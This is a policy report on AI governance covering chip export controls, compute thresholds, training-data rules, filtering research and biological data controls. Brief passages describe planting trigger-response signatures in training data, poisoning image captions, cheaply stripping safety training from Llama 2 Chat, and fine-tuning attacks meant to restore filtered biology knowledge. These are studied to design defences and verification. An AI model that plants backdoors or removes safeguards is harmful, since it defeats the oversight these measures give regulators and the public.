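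Even so, few people claim the gap has closed. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper Global Times cites a CNBC report that tighter controls could widen the gap between the best Chinese and American models through 2027. It also quotes a Chinese industry expert who says the gap "could persist for quite some time" and blames the cost of large training clusters.

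A shortage of chips doesn't necessarily reduce a developer's capabilities to the same degree, because the developer can wait for better algorithms. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives estimates of algorithmic progress that range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At those rates, a developer with a seventh of a rival's compute, roughly China's position against the United States, would reach the rival's present level in six months to almost two years. This assumes that the developer can get the better algorithms and that national compute totals reflect what the leading developers have.

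### Delay, failure, or a push to Chinese industry

Supporters of the controls can point to that delay and argue that it is about to grow. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire concludes that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay. The timing also supports their case, because Huawei's leading chip of 2025 contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, and Epoch expects the remaining stockpile to run out in 2026. If so, the controls had a grace period of several years, and they will affect Chinese models later than they affected Chinese imports.

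The argument that the controls have failed is much stronger if they were meant to keep particular chips from the Chinese army than if they were meant to hold back China's total compute. Chinese companies smuggled chips, rented them and released Kimi K3 anyway, but controls can leak badly and still slow China down. The rules also missed some of their military targets. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) cites a Reuters report that a university with close ties to the Chinese army bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on an American blacklist.

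The controls may also limit how many users Chinese companies can serve more than which models they can train. At the end of 2025, China's legal stock of chips was sixty times the size of the cluster that Sastry and colleagues estimated could train GPT-4 in under six weeks, but serving hundreds of millions of users takes compute every day. Some evidence doesn't fit this interpretation well. Huawei designed its most plentiful chip of 2026 for inference, and Chinese analysts say domestic chips can already handle many inference tasks, whereas DeepSeek's reported trouble was with training. Foreign users can also run models with published weights on their own hardware, which reduces the demand on chips in China.

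Huang argues that the controls help China build its own industry. In The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), he says that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, disagrees and thinks that selling the chips would boost China's industry. Both men have money at stake, Huang in the Chinese market and Amodei in staying ahead of Chinese rivals. Huang's argument has some support. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new AI compute in China, and Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train some. But Huawei's output in 2026 depends on how much memory it can get, so a captive market will not help it much until Chinese memory makers catch up. Beijing has also restricted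 Nvidia's chips even when Washington allowed them, which suggests that it would have protected Huawei to some extent even without the controls.

### What would tell these readings apart

The most useful measurement over the next two years would be how long Chinese models take to match the best American ones. If the controls work with a delay, that lag should grow as Chinese stockpiles run out and American clusters get larger. If the lag holds steady or shrinks while the gap in compute widens, then either compute matters less than supporters of the controls assume or Chinese developers are getting it elsewhere. If the controls mainly limit deployment, the lag should stay short while Chinese companies ration access and raise prices at home. Huang's argument predicts that Chinese output of high-bandwidth memory will exceed Epoch's projections.

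The November 2026 rule also provides a partial test of how much compute Chinese developers rent abroad. Suppliers have a 90-day transition period, which ends around mid-February 2027. If Chinese developers were renting several million H100 equivalents abroad, losing them should quickly lead to slower releases or tighter usage limits. If little changes, either they rented little or the rule is not being enforced, and data centres' customer records would help to tell which.

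How far the controls have set China back is uncertain, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. AI spending has also boomed worldwide since 2022, and China had been trying to build its own chip industry for years before the controls. The United States changed its rules several times, sometimes within months, and Beijing added restrictions of its own. Any estimate of the effect therefore depends on a guess about how many chips Chinese companies would otherwise have bought, and the closest thing to evidence for that number is a licence application from Alibaba.

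## What training compute tells a regulator about a model

To oversee domestic AI developers, a government has to know which models deserve its attention. Legislators have mostly identified them with a threshold of training compute, measured in FLOP. How well this works depends on how accurately anyone can measure the compute and how well it predicts what a model can do.

### Two ways to count

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain two methods. One is the rule of thumb of six FLOP per weight per token. To predict a token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per weight. Working out how to correct the weights afterwards takes about four more operations each, which makes six. Llama 3 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights and trained on about 15.6 trillion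 tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

For Apertus, this formula came within about 7 percent of the developers' own figure. It works less well for models that use only some of their weights on each token, and for post-training in which a model generates its own training text. Generating a token takes only the two operations per weight, but developers often discard most of the text. The Commission requires them to count the compute used to generate the discarded text too, unless the text is public. In its example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. If all the samples are equally long, generating them takes 100 × 2 = 200 units of compute and training on ten takes 10 × 6 = 60. The total of 260 is more than four times what the formula gives for the ten alone.

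The other method, which Sastry and colleagues applied to GPT-4, estimates compute from hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their rated speed and their utilisation. The Commission applies it to an unnamed language model whose developers reported 370,000 hours on H100 chips. At 50 percent utilisation, that gives about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. But the model has only a billion weights, so by the first formula it would need to have trained on about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as any other language model in the Commission's examples. Either utilisation was far below 50 percent or the chips spent much of their time on something else.

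Utilisation is the weak point of the hardware method. In *Thomson* (2026), the developers of two language models apply the method to each stage of training. Using utilisation rates measured on the smaller model, they estimate that training the larger one took 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 2.2 times what they would have got by assuming 30 percent throughout. The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 percent, and a guessed utilisation rate can easily put the estimate outside that margin. An outsider who knows only which chips were used and for how long can still calculate a ceiling by assuming that the chips ran at full speed. For the larger Thomson model the ceiling is 7.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which is enough to show that the model falls below the EU's main threshold of 10²⁵.

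### Why regulators use it

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) lists the features that make training compute useful for regulation. One is that a developer can estimate it before a large run begins. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, often before training ends. The developer gives its estimate to two significant figures and explains the method. A developer that expects to stay below the threshold must keep counting throughout the model's life, because any further training it does adds to the total.

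Training compute is also easy to calculate. The Commission decided that it could not list every ability that makes a model general-purpose, and it wanted a criterion that small developers could easily check themselves. A developer that uses a large amount of compute can probably also afford to comply with demanding rules.

A model's training compute is easy to check only for someone who has the records, as cloud companies often do. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on what developers report about their own compute. None has an independent technical way to confirm the figures or find undeclared training runs.

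Compute's most important feature for a regulator is its link to capability, which *Training Compute Thresholds* acknowledges may also be its most controversial. The link rests on the scaling laws, so it would weaken if developers moved to methods that do not follow them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds that capability is itself an imperfect proxy for risk, so compute is two steps removed from the risk a regulator wants to assess. Two equally capable models can pose very different risks if one runs behind its developer's safeguards and anyone can download the other.

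### What the thresholds trigger

| Rule | Threshold | Duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | Document the model, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | Also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from attack |
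| US executive order of 2023, revoked in January 2025 | 10²⁶ operations | Report the training run and the results of safety tests |
| The same order, models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10²³ operations | The same reports |
| California, New York and Illinois | 10²⁶ operations | Publish information about the model, report critical safety incidents; further duties for companies with revenue above $500 million |

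Llama 3 405B was trained with almost four times the compute at which European regulators presume systemic risk (10²⁵ operations), but little more than a third of the American threshold (10²⁶). No known model had reached the American threshold when lawmakers set it. In *Data-Centric AI Governance*, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) collected compute estimates for nine models of the time, of which only GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 exceeded 10²⁵ and none reached 10²⁶. They consider such thresholds arbitrary, with no basis in what the models can do.

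The EU's lower threshold depended heavily on which models the Commission used as examples. The Commission first proposed 10²², according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final guidelines by the law firm Orrick. It raised the threshold to 10²³ because the models below that level in its sample came from universities and non-profits that had built them only for research.

Under the EU's AI Act, training compute above 10²⁵ operations creates only a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk partly by whether a model matches the most advanced ones, and that standard rises every year while the threshold stays fixed unless the Commission changes it. A developer above the threshold can therefore argue that its model is no longer among the most advanced, although the Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason for exemption. The Commission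 can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a proposal to raise the threshold to 10²⁶. The US Treasury has proposed dropping compute thresholds from its rules on outbound investment.

Proposals for international agreements vary even more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight, four of which set compute limits. The strictest would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have stopped Apertus, and two would allow up to 10²⁷. This thousandfold range probably reflects differences in how much risk the drafters would accept and how much capability they would give up, rather than disagreement about what compute measures.

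### How capability comes apart from training compute

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call capability improvements that do not come from a better base model *non-model gains*. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in rules that spread responsibility beyond model developers, but their examples don't depend on that interest.

Inference scaling is the clearest case. Developers now use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to make longer reasoning more effective. As a result, a small model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one. With one such technique, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4 billion weights performed as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek reported that its V3.2 model beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many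 tokens.

If extra inference is worth a tenfold increase in training compute, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP can do what legislators expected of one trained with 10²⁵. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) uses a hundredfold difference as an illustration, not a measurement. Owners of large models can buy more inference too, so the ranking of models by ability may change fairly little. Like algorithmic progress, inference scaling therefore mainly weakens thresholds meant to mark where a particular danger begins. It also makes a model's abilities depend on how much inference users later buy, which the developer cannot know when it files its estimate.

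Other gains come from the software around a model, often called a *scaffold*, which gives it tools, memory and instructions, or lets several copies divide up a task. Google's Big Sleep connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such system to find a previously unknown security flaw in software. Goemans and colleagues point out that outsiders have since built comparable systems, and that published scaffold designs spread freely. Building a scaffold takes skill and some inference compute, but very little compute compared with a frontier training run.

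Access to restricted material can also make a model more capable. Governments hold expertise, hardware and classified data that no developer can include in its tests. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised datasets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would have. Outsiders cannot easily estimate the effect of secret data, but few organisations have such data.

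Post-training is a smaller problem for the law, because both the EU and Illinois count its compute toward a model's total. But they count all FLOP equally, and a FLOP of reinforcement learning may add more capability than one of pre-training. One proposal in *How to Catch a GPU* would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP but limit post-training to 10²³. The lower limit makes sense only if the proposal's drafters thought post-training gave more capability for the same compute.

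Some models also need less training, partly because of algorithmic progress and partly because narrow models can beat general ones at their own task. Gupta and colleagues compare two systems that pick out objects in images. The one with 170 million weights scored 81.7 on a standard test, and the one with 3 billion scored 73.4. This is weak evidence against the thresholds, because it concerns model size rather than training compute, and the EU and Illinois rules apply only to general-purpose models. It does support Sastry and colleagues' concession that specialised systems need other rules.

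A developer can also stay below a threshold by building on existing models. In Europe, when a model is distilled from another, the compute that trained the parent model does not count towards the new model's total. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it only if the modification takes more than about a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission admits that few modifications currently qualify. It reasons that large changes take a lot of compute. However, removing the safety training from Llama 2 Chat took very little.

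Ansari concludes that training compute does not determine capability at the frontier, but the evidence supports a weaker conclusion. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that many of the best-known gains from scaffolds, including Big Sleep, came from models at or near the frontier, so the base model still limits what scaffolds can achieve. High training compute is still a good reason to examine a model, but low training compute is no longer much reassurance.

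### Could a regulator count inference instead?

Ansari found that none of the threshold rules covers inference. Extending them would be awkward because inference, unlike a training run, continues for as long as people use the model, so its total compute mainly reflects the model's popularity. A chatbot that answers millions of simple questions may use far more compute than a group running one long search for software flaws.

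Providers could measure the compute used for inference. Ansari rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference and finds that the technology for fifteen of them is already in commercial use. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, for instance, record the tokens each request uses, including those spent on reasoning. But the rating means only that the technology exists. A second rater checked seven of the twenty and gave five of them the same rating. Ansari judges none of the mechanisms adequate against a state that runs the model itself, and they largely don't cover open-weight models on private hardware.

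Goemans and colleagues also doubt that the inference needed for misuse would stand out in a cloud company's records. They suggest checking the logs only when a spike in compute coincides with a warning from an automated content filter, but concede that privacy law and cost might rule this out. Inference records therefore look more useful for investigating a suspicious customer than for deciding which models to regulate.

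### Testing capabilities

Developers already use capability as a trigger in their own policies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each commit to stronger security and safeguards once a model reaches a defined level of ability. Capability tests measure danger more directly than a FLOP count does. A regulator could test a small model just as well as a large one, regardless of the compute used to train it.

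However, the tests need a finished or nearly finished model, and a poor result may mean only that the testers didn't find the right prompts or tools. Goemans and colleagues propose that evaluators estimate what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, rather than the most it could ever do. They also propose repeating the tests after release as people discover new techniques. Both changes make testing more realistic and more expensive, and a regulator couldn't test every model this way.

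Ansari therefore treats compute thresholds as a useful pre-screen that can't work alone. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* similarly argues that compute and capability thresholds do different jobs and neither can replace the other. But if a regulator tests only models above the compute threshold, it will miss the same models the threshold misses. The Commission can avoid this by using its power to designate models below 10²⁵, provided that someone alerts it to them.

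### Regulating the company

Another option is to regulate the organisation, which is called *entity-based regulation*. Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan wrote a paper on it in 2025 for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The rules might require a company to have a safety team, channels for reporting problems, or a review before it releases a model with longer reasoning. Goemans and colleagues like the approach because it covers everything a company does, including new scaffolds and inference settings that don't add to a model's training compute. They also note that it is hard to apply when many people modify an open-weight model and nobody is clearly responsible, that licensing can protect established firms from competition, and that companies may satisfy the rules on paper without changing how they work.

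A company-based rule still needs a way to pick the companies. Revenue is easy to check because companies already report it, but it doesn't measure AI development. A threshold of half a billion dollars a year would include many supermarket chains and could miss a well-funded start-up that trains a frontier model before it has much to sell.

Illinois uses both compute and revenue to decide which rules apply to a developer. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains one must publish basic facts about it when releasing it, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. If the developer and its affiliates also earned more than $500 million in the previous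 year, it must publish a safety framework from 2028 and pay for an independent audit every year. It must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and New York use the same two figures. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois was the first state to require outside audits.

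The heavier duties apply only to developers that pass both the compute and revenue thresholds. This spares small developers the expense, and counting affiliates stops a large company from avoiding the duties through a small subsidiary. But a start-up with a dangerous model and little revenue escapes the audit, and a very large company escapes the whole law if it trains each model with less than 10²⁶ operations, however capable the models become through inference and tools. Letting either threshold trigger the duties would not work, because the revenue test would then cover large companies such as supermarkets.

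Spending on AI research and development would be a better second trigger for this purpose. It identifies companies that work on AI, including both the start-up and the company with many models just under the limit. It is harder to measure, because companies have considerable freedom in deciding what to book as AI research. Annual accounts also reach a regulator months after the money is spent, whereas a developer can estimate its training compute before the run starts.

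## Training data as a target

Because training compute is a weak guide to what a model can do, some critics of compute thresholds would look at its training data instead. Developers assemble the training text before a run begins, and it largely determines which facts the model can learn. This makes the data worth observing, but it is hard to withhold because files are easy to copy.

### The copying problem

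The Apertus team trained its larger model on 15 trillion tokens. A token of English text takes up about 4 bytes, so:

15 × 10¹² tokens × 4 bytes = 6 × 10¹³ bytes = 60 terabytes

A training dataset of about 60 terabytes fits on three ordinary 20-terabyte hard drives. A 10-gigabit-per-second internet connection, which many universities and companies have, could carry it in about 13 hours.

Language models learn mostly from text that anyone can access, and many people and organisations already hold copies of most of it. Common Crawl, a non-profit, publishes copies of billions of web pages, and anyone who had downloaded them before a ban would still have them afterwards. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, consider it infeasible to ban scraping, the automated copying of web pages, and note that researchers and archivists rely on it too. However, some valuable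 data is private, such as Google's email and search records, and some restricted biological datasets may be scarce enough to control.

Developers can also make their own data. Chan and colleagues cite experiments in which artificial text gave a significant part of the benefit of human text in pre-training. Reinforcement-learning environments further reduce the need for human text. These programs set a task and check the result, for example by running code the model has written, and the model trains on its own attempts. Both methods use compute to produce data, so limiting this supply of data means limiting access to chips.

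Compute can even substitute for careful data selection. Mohri (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that sufficiently large models learn useful things from very noisy web text, and derived how much compute a developer needs before filtering a given pool of text for quality stops helping. If a government managed to withhold well-curated text, it would therefore probably hurt developers with little compute most.

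### What copyright suits change

Copyright gives authors a legal claim on much of this text, and they have brought dozens of lawsuits against AI companies. The first major case to settle was Bartz v. Anthropic. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on their books was fair use, the exception in US copyright law that permits some unlicensed copying. He also ruled that the company had broken the law by saving more than 7 million pirated books in a "central library". According to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*, a trial could have led to damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

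Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in a settlement over books used to train Claude, and a second judge gave final approval in July 2026. That comes to about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 books, according to the Associated Press' *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026). The sum is about fifteen times what renting the chips to train GPT-4 would have cost, based on figures from Sastry and colleagues.

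The settlement has no obvious effect on capability. TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026) reports that Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, but that does not remove what its models learned from them. Buying books is a cheap, lawful alternative, and authors cannot stop a bookshop from selling them to an AI company. Los Angeles Times' *Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them, which Alsup found was fair use. If a second-hand book costs $10, buying 7 million would cost $70 million before scanning, less than a twentieth of the settlement.

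Other courts could still decide differently. Thirteen authors who lost to Meta on the same question have asked for permission to appeal, arguing that judges have already reached different conclusions, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. If an appeals court decided that training requires a licence, developers in the United States would have to pay or leave works out, and leaving out enough of them might weaken their models. Developers in a rival country could go on using the same books, so the rule would not deny the rival a capability and might put American developers at a disadvantage.

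Voluntary licences also mainly transfer money from developers to data owners. In 2024, for example, Reddit licensed its users' posts to Google. Developers can all use the same data at once, so an owner can license an archive to every developer that can afford it. An exclusive licence could keep material from competitors, but only if they couldn't already get it from the open web.

### A public data trust

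Individual authors have almost no bargaining power, because leaving out one person's work makes no noticeable difference to a model. Chan and colleagues propose pooling that power in a national public trust. The trust would scrape the web, add user data and human feedback, and license the collection to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. The money would go to funds for artists and other people whose work the models draw on or replace. The trust could also require audits or limits on how people access a model as a condition of the licence.

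The trust would not stop anyone from scraping. It would rely on developers promising to use only its data, and Chan and colleagues suggest three ways to check that they do:

1. The trust plants secret signatures in the data, each pairing an input with an unlikely response. A model trained on the data should give the planted responses and other models should not. In earlier research, altering 0.01 percent of a set of captioned images was enough to make a model produce a chosen caption.
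2. The developer hands over snapshots of the weights from throughout training, with a record of the data used between them. The trust repeats parts of the training and compares the results. It also checks that the first snapshot is random, because otherwise the developer could have trained on other data beforehand.
3. A cloud company compares a fingerprint of the model it is about to run with a fingerprint of the model the trust checked, and refuses to run it if they differ.

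Chan and colleagues acknowledge the weaknesses of these checks. A developer can pass the signature test by training on its own data as well as the trust's. Repeating parts of the training takes a lot of compute, requires the developer to reveal its weights, and isn't formally guaranteed to catch cheating. The fingerprint check doesn't work if the developer runs the model on its own chips. It is also a form of compute governance, because it depends on a cloud company refusing service.

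Developers would need a reason to join the trust. One is legal protection, since most pages in Common Crawl carry no licence and the trust could be given the power to license them. Alsup's ruling weakens that incentive in the United States, because on his reasoning a developer that gets text lawfully needs no licence to train on it. The alternatives Chan and colleagues propose are a Fair Trade-style certificate or a law that requires the trust's permission for commercial training on scraped data. They also expected artificial data to erode the trust's bargaining power, and advised setting it up early.

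If the aim is to share the proceeds of AI, a levy on AI revenue would be simpler than regulating training data, because no one would have to verify what data AI companies used. Chan and colleagues mention a Canadian precedent, a charge on cassette and CD sales that goes to the country's artists. Canada can collect it without knowing which songs anyone copied.

### Disclosure in California and Europe

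California's AB 2013, passed in 2024, requires developers to publish high-level summaries of the data used to train their AI systems. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained its chatbot Grok on one of her drawings. The summary might tell her where a dataset came from and when xAI collected it, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works.

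The EU's AI Act requires a public summary of training data. The Commission's template includes the main datasets and the web domains that supplied the most text, but not individual works. The Act's copyright rules also cover owners' requests to keep their works out of training data. The Apertus team honoured such requests and still had enough text, though it may have lost some good sources.

In *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) defend the California law by comparing the summaries to ingredient labels. To show what transparency can do, they cite researchers who found child sexual abuse material in a widely used image dataset. But those researchers could examine the dataset itself, and a general description would probably not have revealed the problem.

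xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued to block the law in December 2025. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, the company argues that the law unconstitutionally compels it to speak, destroys the value of its trade secrets and is too vague. A federal judge refused to suspend the law, and an appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026 but had not published a decision ten days later. If it decides that compelled disclosure must pass the strictest constitutional test, the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois could fall too. Because those laws rely on compute thresholds, the case could do more damage to compute-based regulation than to rules about data.

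### Does risk follow data more closely than size?

Gupta and colleagues argue that a model becomes dangerous only when it is combined with particular data and used for a particular purpose. For example, they say a model with trillions of weights that had read only Shakespeare might never be able to reason about designing chemical weapons. They suggest that a model first needs more weights to become fluent, but after that gains more from better data than from greater size. In one example, after specialised training, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights answered questions better than GPT-3.5, which is generally much stronger.

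Gupta and colleagues argue that a little harmful material matters even in a huge dataset. Models are more likely to memorise unusual examples than typical ones, so ordinary text doesn't dilute the dangerous parts. Researchers have got ChatGPT to reproduce personal information about dozens of people from its training data. Gupta and colleagues would therefore have developers filter their data and document its sources, and apply existing laws on personal information, child abuse material and classified documents to training sets. This would prevent some harmful abilities before developers used any compute on training.

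Part of Gupta and colleagues' own analysis counts against filtering training data. They distinguish retrieving a fact from deriving something new, and give the example of a model that combines a physics textbook and a chemistry textbook to build a toy rocket. A developer can remove rocket manuals from the training data but can hardly remove all the physics. Similarly, a model can learn much of what it needs for hacking from ordinary code. Filtering should therefore work best on abilities that depend on specific, uncommon facts. Gupta and colleagues also count whatever a model reads while in use as data, which a filter on training text does not affect.

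### Filtering what a model learns

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of this idea. The researchers, from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tried to build models with little knowledge of biology relevant to weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, using the full data for some and filtered data for others. By the usual rule of thumb, each run took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/300 of the compute for Apertus.

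The filter began with a list of technical terms drawn from about 24,000 documents on the subject. Software flagged the training documents that contained at least two of the terms, about 8 percent of the total. In the strictest version, the group deleted everything flagged. In another, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the compute used for training.

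O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent of the original questions right, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on a version in which the model rated each answer separately. They did as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge.

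The filtered models also resisted tampering. O'Brien and colleagues trained them further on 300 million tokens of the missing biology, in up to 10,000 steps, but the models recovered little of it. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Resistance to tampering matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can retrain them. The attack took only 17 hours on two chips, but an attacker also needs suitable text. Producing the benchmark and its datasets cost more than $200,000, and the group suspects that good data may become an attacker's main obstacle.

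The protection from filtering has limits. When the researchers put a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, the filtered models could use it to answer the questions, so a model with web search could look up what filtering had removed. Another safeguard, which scrambles a model's processing of dangerous topics, prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. Filtering also seems to work for precise facts but not for tendencies such as producing abusive language. The models tested were also far weaker than leading ones.

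Some evidence suggests that filtering works better as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because their models, which had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, were too small to have measurable dangerous abilities. Removing whole documents made the largest model as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the compute. Removing only the medical tokens within documents made it as bad as one trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. The filtered models scored around chance on medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

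The trend may not hold for frontier models, since Apertus has almost forty times as many weights as the largest of these models. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from stray phrases in English documents. Mohri found that large models learn from very noisy data, which raises a similar worry because no filter catches everything. A very capable model might also work out the filtered-out facts from the biology and chemistry left in its training data.

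Even so, filtering is the one data measure here with good evidence that it limits capability. So far, developers decide how much to filter. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies mentioned filtering harmful content but did not say precisely what they had removed or how well it had worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing personal data and sexual content from a new model's training data and leaves filters for specific harms to future work. A government could require developers in its jurisdiction to use such filters and test the result by questioning the model, which is much easier than reading 60 terabytes of data. The filters would hinder legitimate researchers who want help with the same biology, although O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running its own model could give trusted users a separate database.

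### Where data is informative

A regulator can learn more about an AI system from specialised training data than from general web text, because most developers draw on much the same web pages. For example, if a system is trained on the Zhousidun dataset of radar and missile parts on destroyers, a regulator can tell what it is for, even if it is far too small to reach any compute threshold.

The data a developer removed can be as informative as the data it kept, especially before it releases a model's weights. Instead of the whole corpus, a regulator needs a list of the specialised datasets, the filtering rules and some samples of the deleted data, which it can compare with the model's test results. Public summaries aren't detailed enough to provide this, but the EU's separate duty to document a model gives regulators a way to request it confidentially. That confidentiality would also address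 much of xAI's complaint about trade secrets.

Data records still depend on the developer's honesty. Outsiders would have little chance of noticing a secret dataset, since even a few terabytes of extra text would barely change the length of a training run. The records are therefore useful to a regulator that can punish false statements, but much less useful for finding out what a hostile laboratory abroad is building.

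## Biological data as a special case

Governments can do little to withhold web text, because so many people already hold copies. But some biological data comes only from laboratory measurements, which are often slow and expensive and which few groups have the skill to make. Until this data is first released, whoever holds it can decide who else gets it. A few researchers therefore think that controlling data would work better than controlling compute against one danger, AI that could help someone design a virus capable of causing a pandemic.

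### Which models and which data

Chatbots might help people with little training learn what experts already know. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* contrasts this with models built for biologists, some of which could advance the scientific frontier and make deadlier attacks possible. Many of these models work much like language models. Biologists write proteins and genomes as strings of letters, one for each amino acid or DNA base, so a developer can train a model to predict the next letter. A model that does this well has learned patterns that evolution left in the sequences, and researchers use it to judge whether a mutation is harmful or to propose new sequences. Other models, such as AlphaFold, specialise in predicting a single property.

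A developer can train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, but a genome model takes in one string of letters and returns another. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that such a model has no concept of the user's intent and so cannot refuse. Safeguards have to come from outside the model, through limits on who uses it, monitoring of its use, or control of its training data.

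Sequence data is plentiful and mostly public. One public database, UniRef, holds 365 million protein sequences, according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. Functional data is much scarcer. It consists of laboratory measurements that link a sequence to what the organism does, such as how easily a virus spreads. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* describes this shortage as a current barrier to more capable models. It says the shortage may ease because machines do a growing share of laboratory work and researchers can already rent automated "cloud labs" and run them remotely.

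Storage is concentrated too. War on the Rocks notes that one American agency, the National Center for Biotechnology Information, hosts several databases that open science worldwide depends on, and that China regularly imports data from them. But this gives the United States influence only over data that the repositories have not yet shared. The 8.8 trillion letters of DNA collected for Evo 2, a large genome model, would fill less than nine terabytes as plain text, about a seventh of the Apertus corpus, so they are just as easy to copy.

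### What happened when developers left viruses out

Evo 2 is the best-documented attempt to limit a biological model through its training data. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe training it on DNA from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms, and publishing the weights, code and data. They left out the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus. Eukaryotes include all animals and plants, so the exclusion covered far more than the viruses that cause human diseases.

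The Evo 2 team checked the effect of the exclusion in three ways. First, the model predicted the genomes of the excluded viruses poorly. Second, the probability it gave to a mutated sequence correlated with laboratory measurements of how well the resulting protein worked for other organisms, but not for viruses that infect humans. Third, when the team tried to get the model to produce human viral proteins, the output was effectively random.

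The model still did well on other tasks, such as predicting which mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, are harmful. The protein model ESM3 also did noticeably worse on virus-related tests after its developers removed viral proteins from its training data. Excluding viral data mainly hinders people who study human viruses for good reasons, since a model trained without data on those viruses is little use for designing vaccines against them.

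The loss did not prove fully durable, because later work partly restored the missing ability.

Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told Axios, in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), that there is no expert-backed guidance on which data poses a meaningful risk, so some developers make their best guess about what to leave out of training. Their choices don't bind other developers, and the excluded data stays online.

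### Biosecurity Data Levels

Pannu and others propose restricting the data at its source in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), published in *Science* that February. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, by Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), sets out the proposal in more technical detail. The framework expands on an earlier, more general call for data controls by more than 100 researchers, four of whom co-wrote the *Science* paper. That call was linked to the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar conference, where geneticists discussed the safety of genetic engineering. Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026) mistakenly reported that all of them had published the framework.

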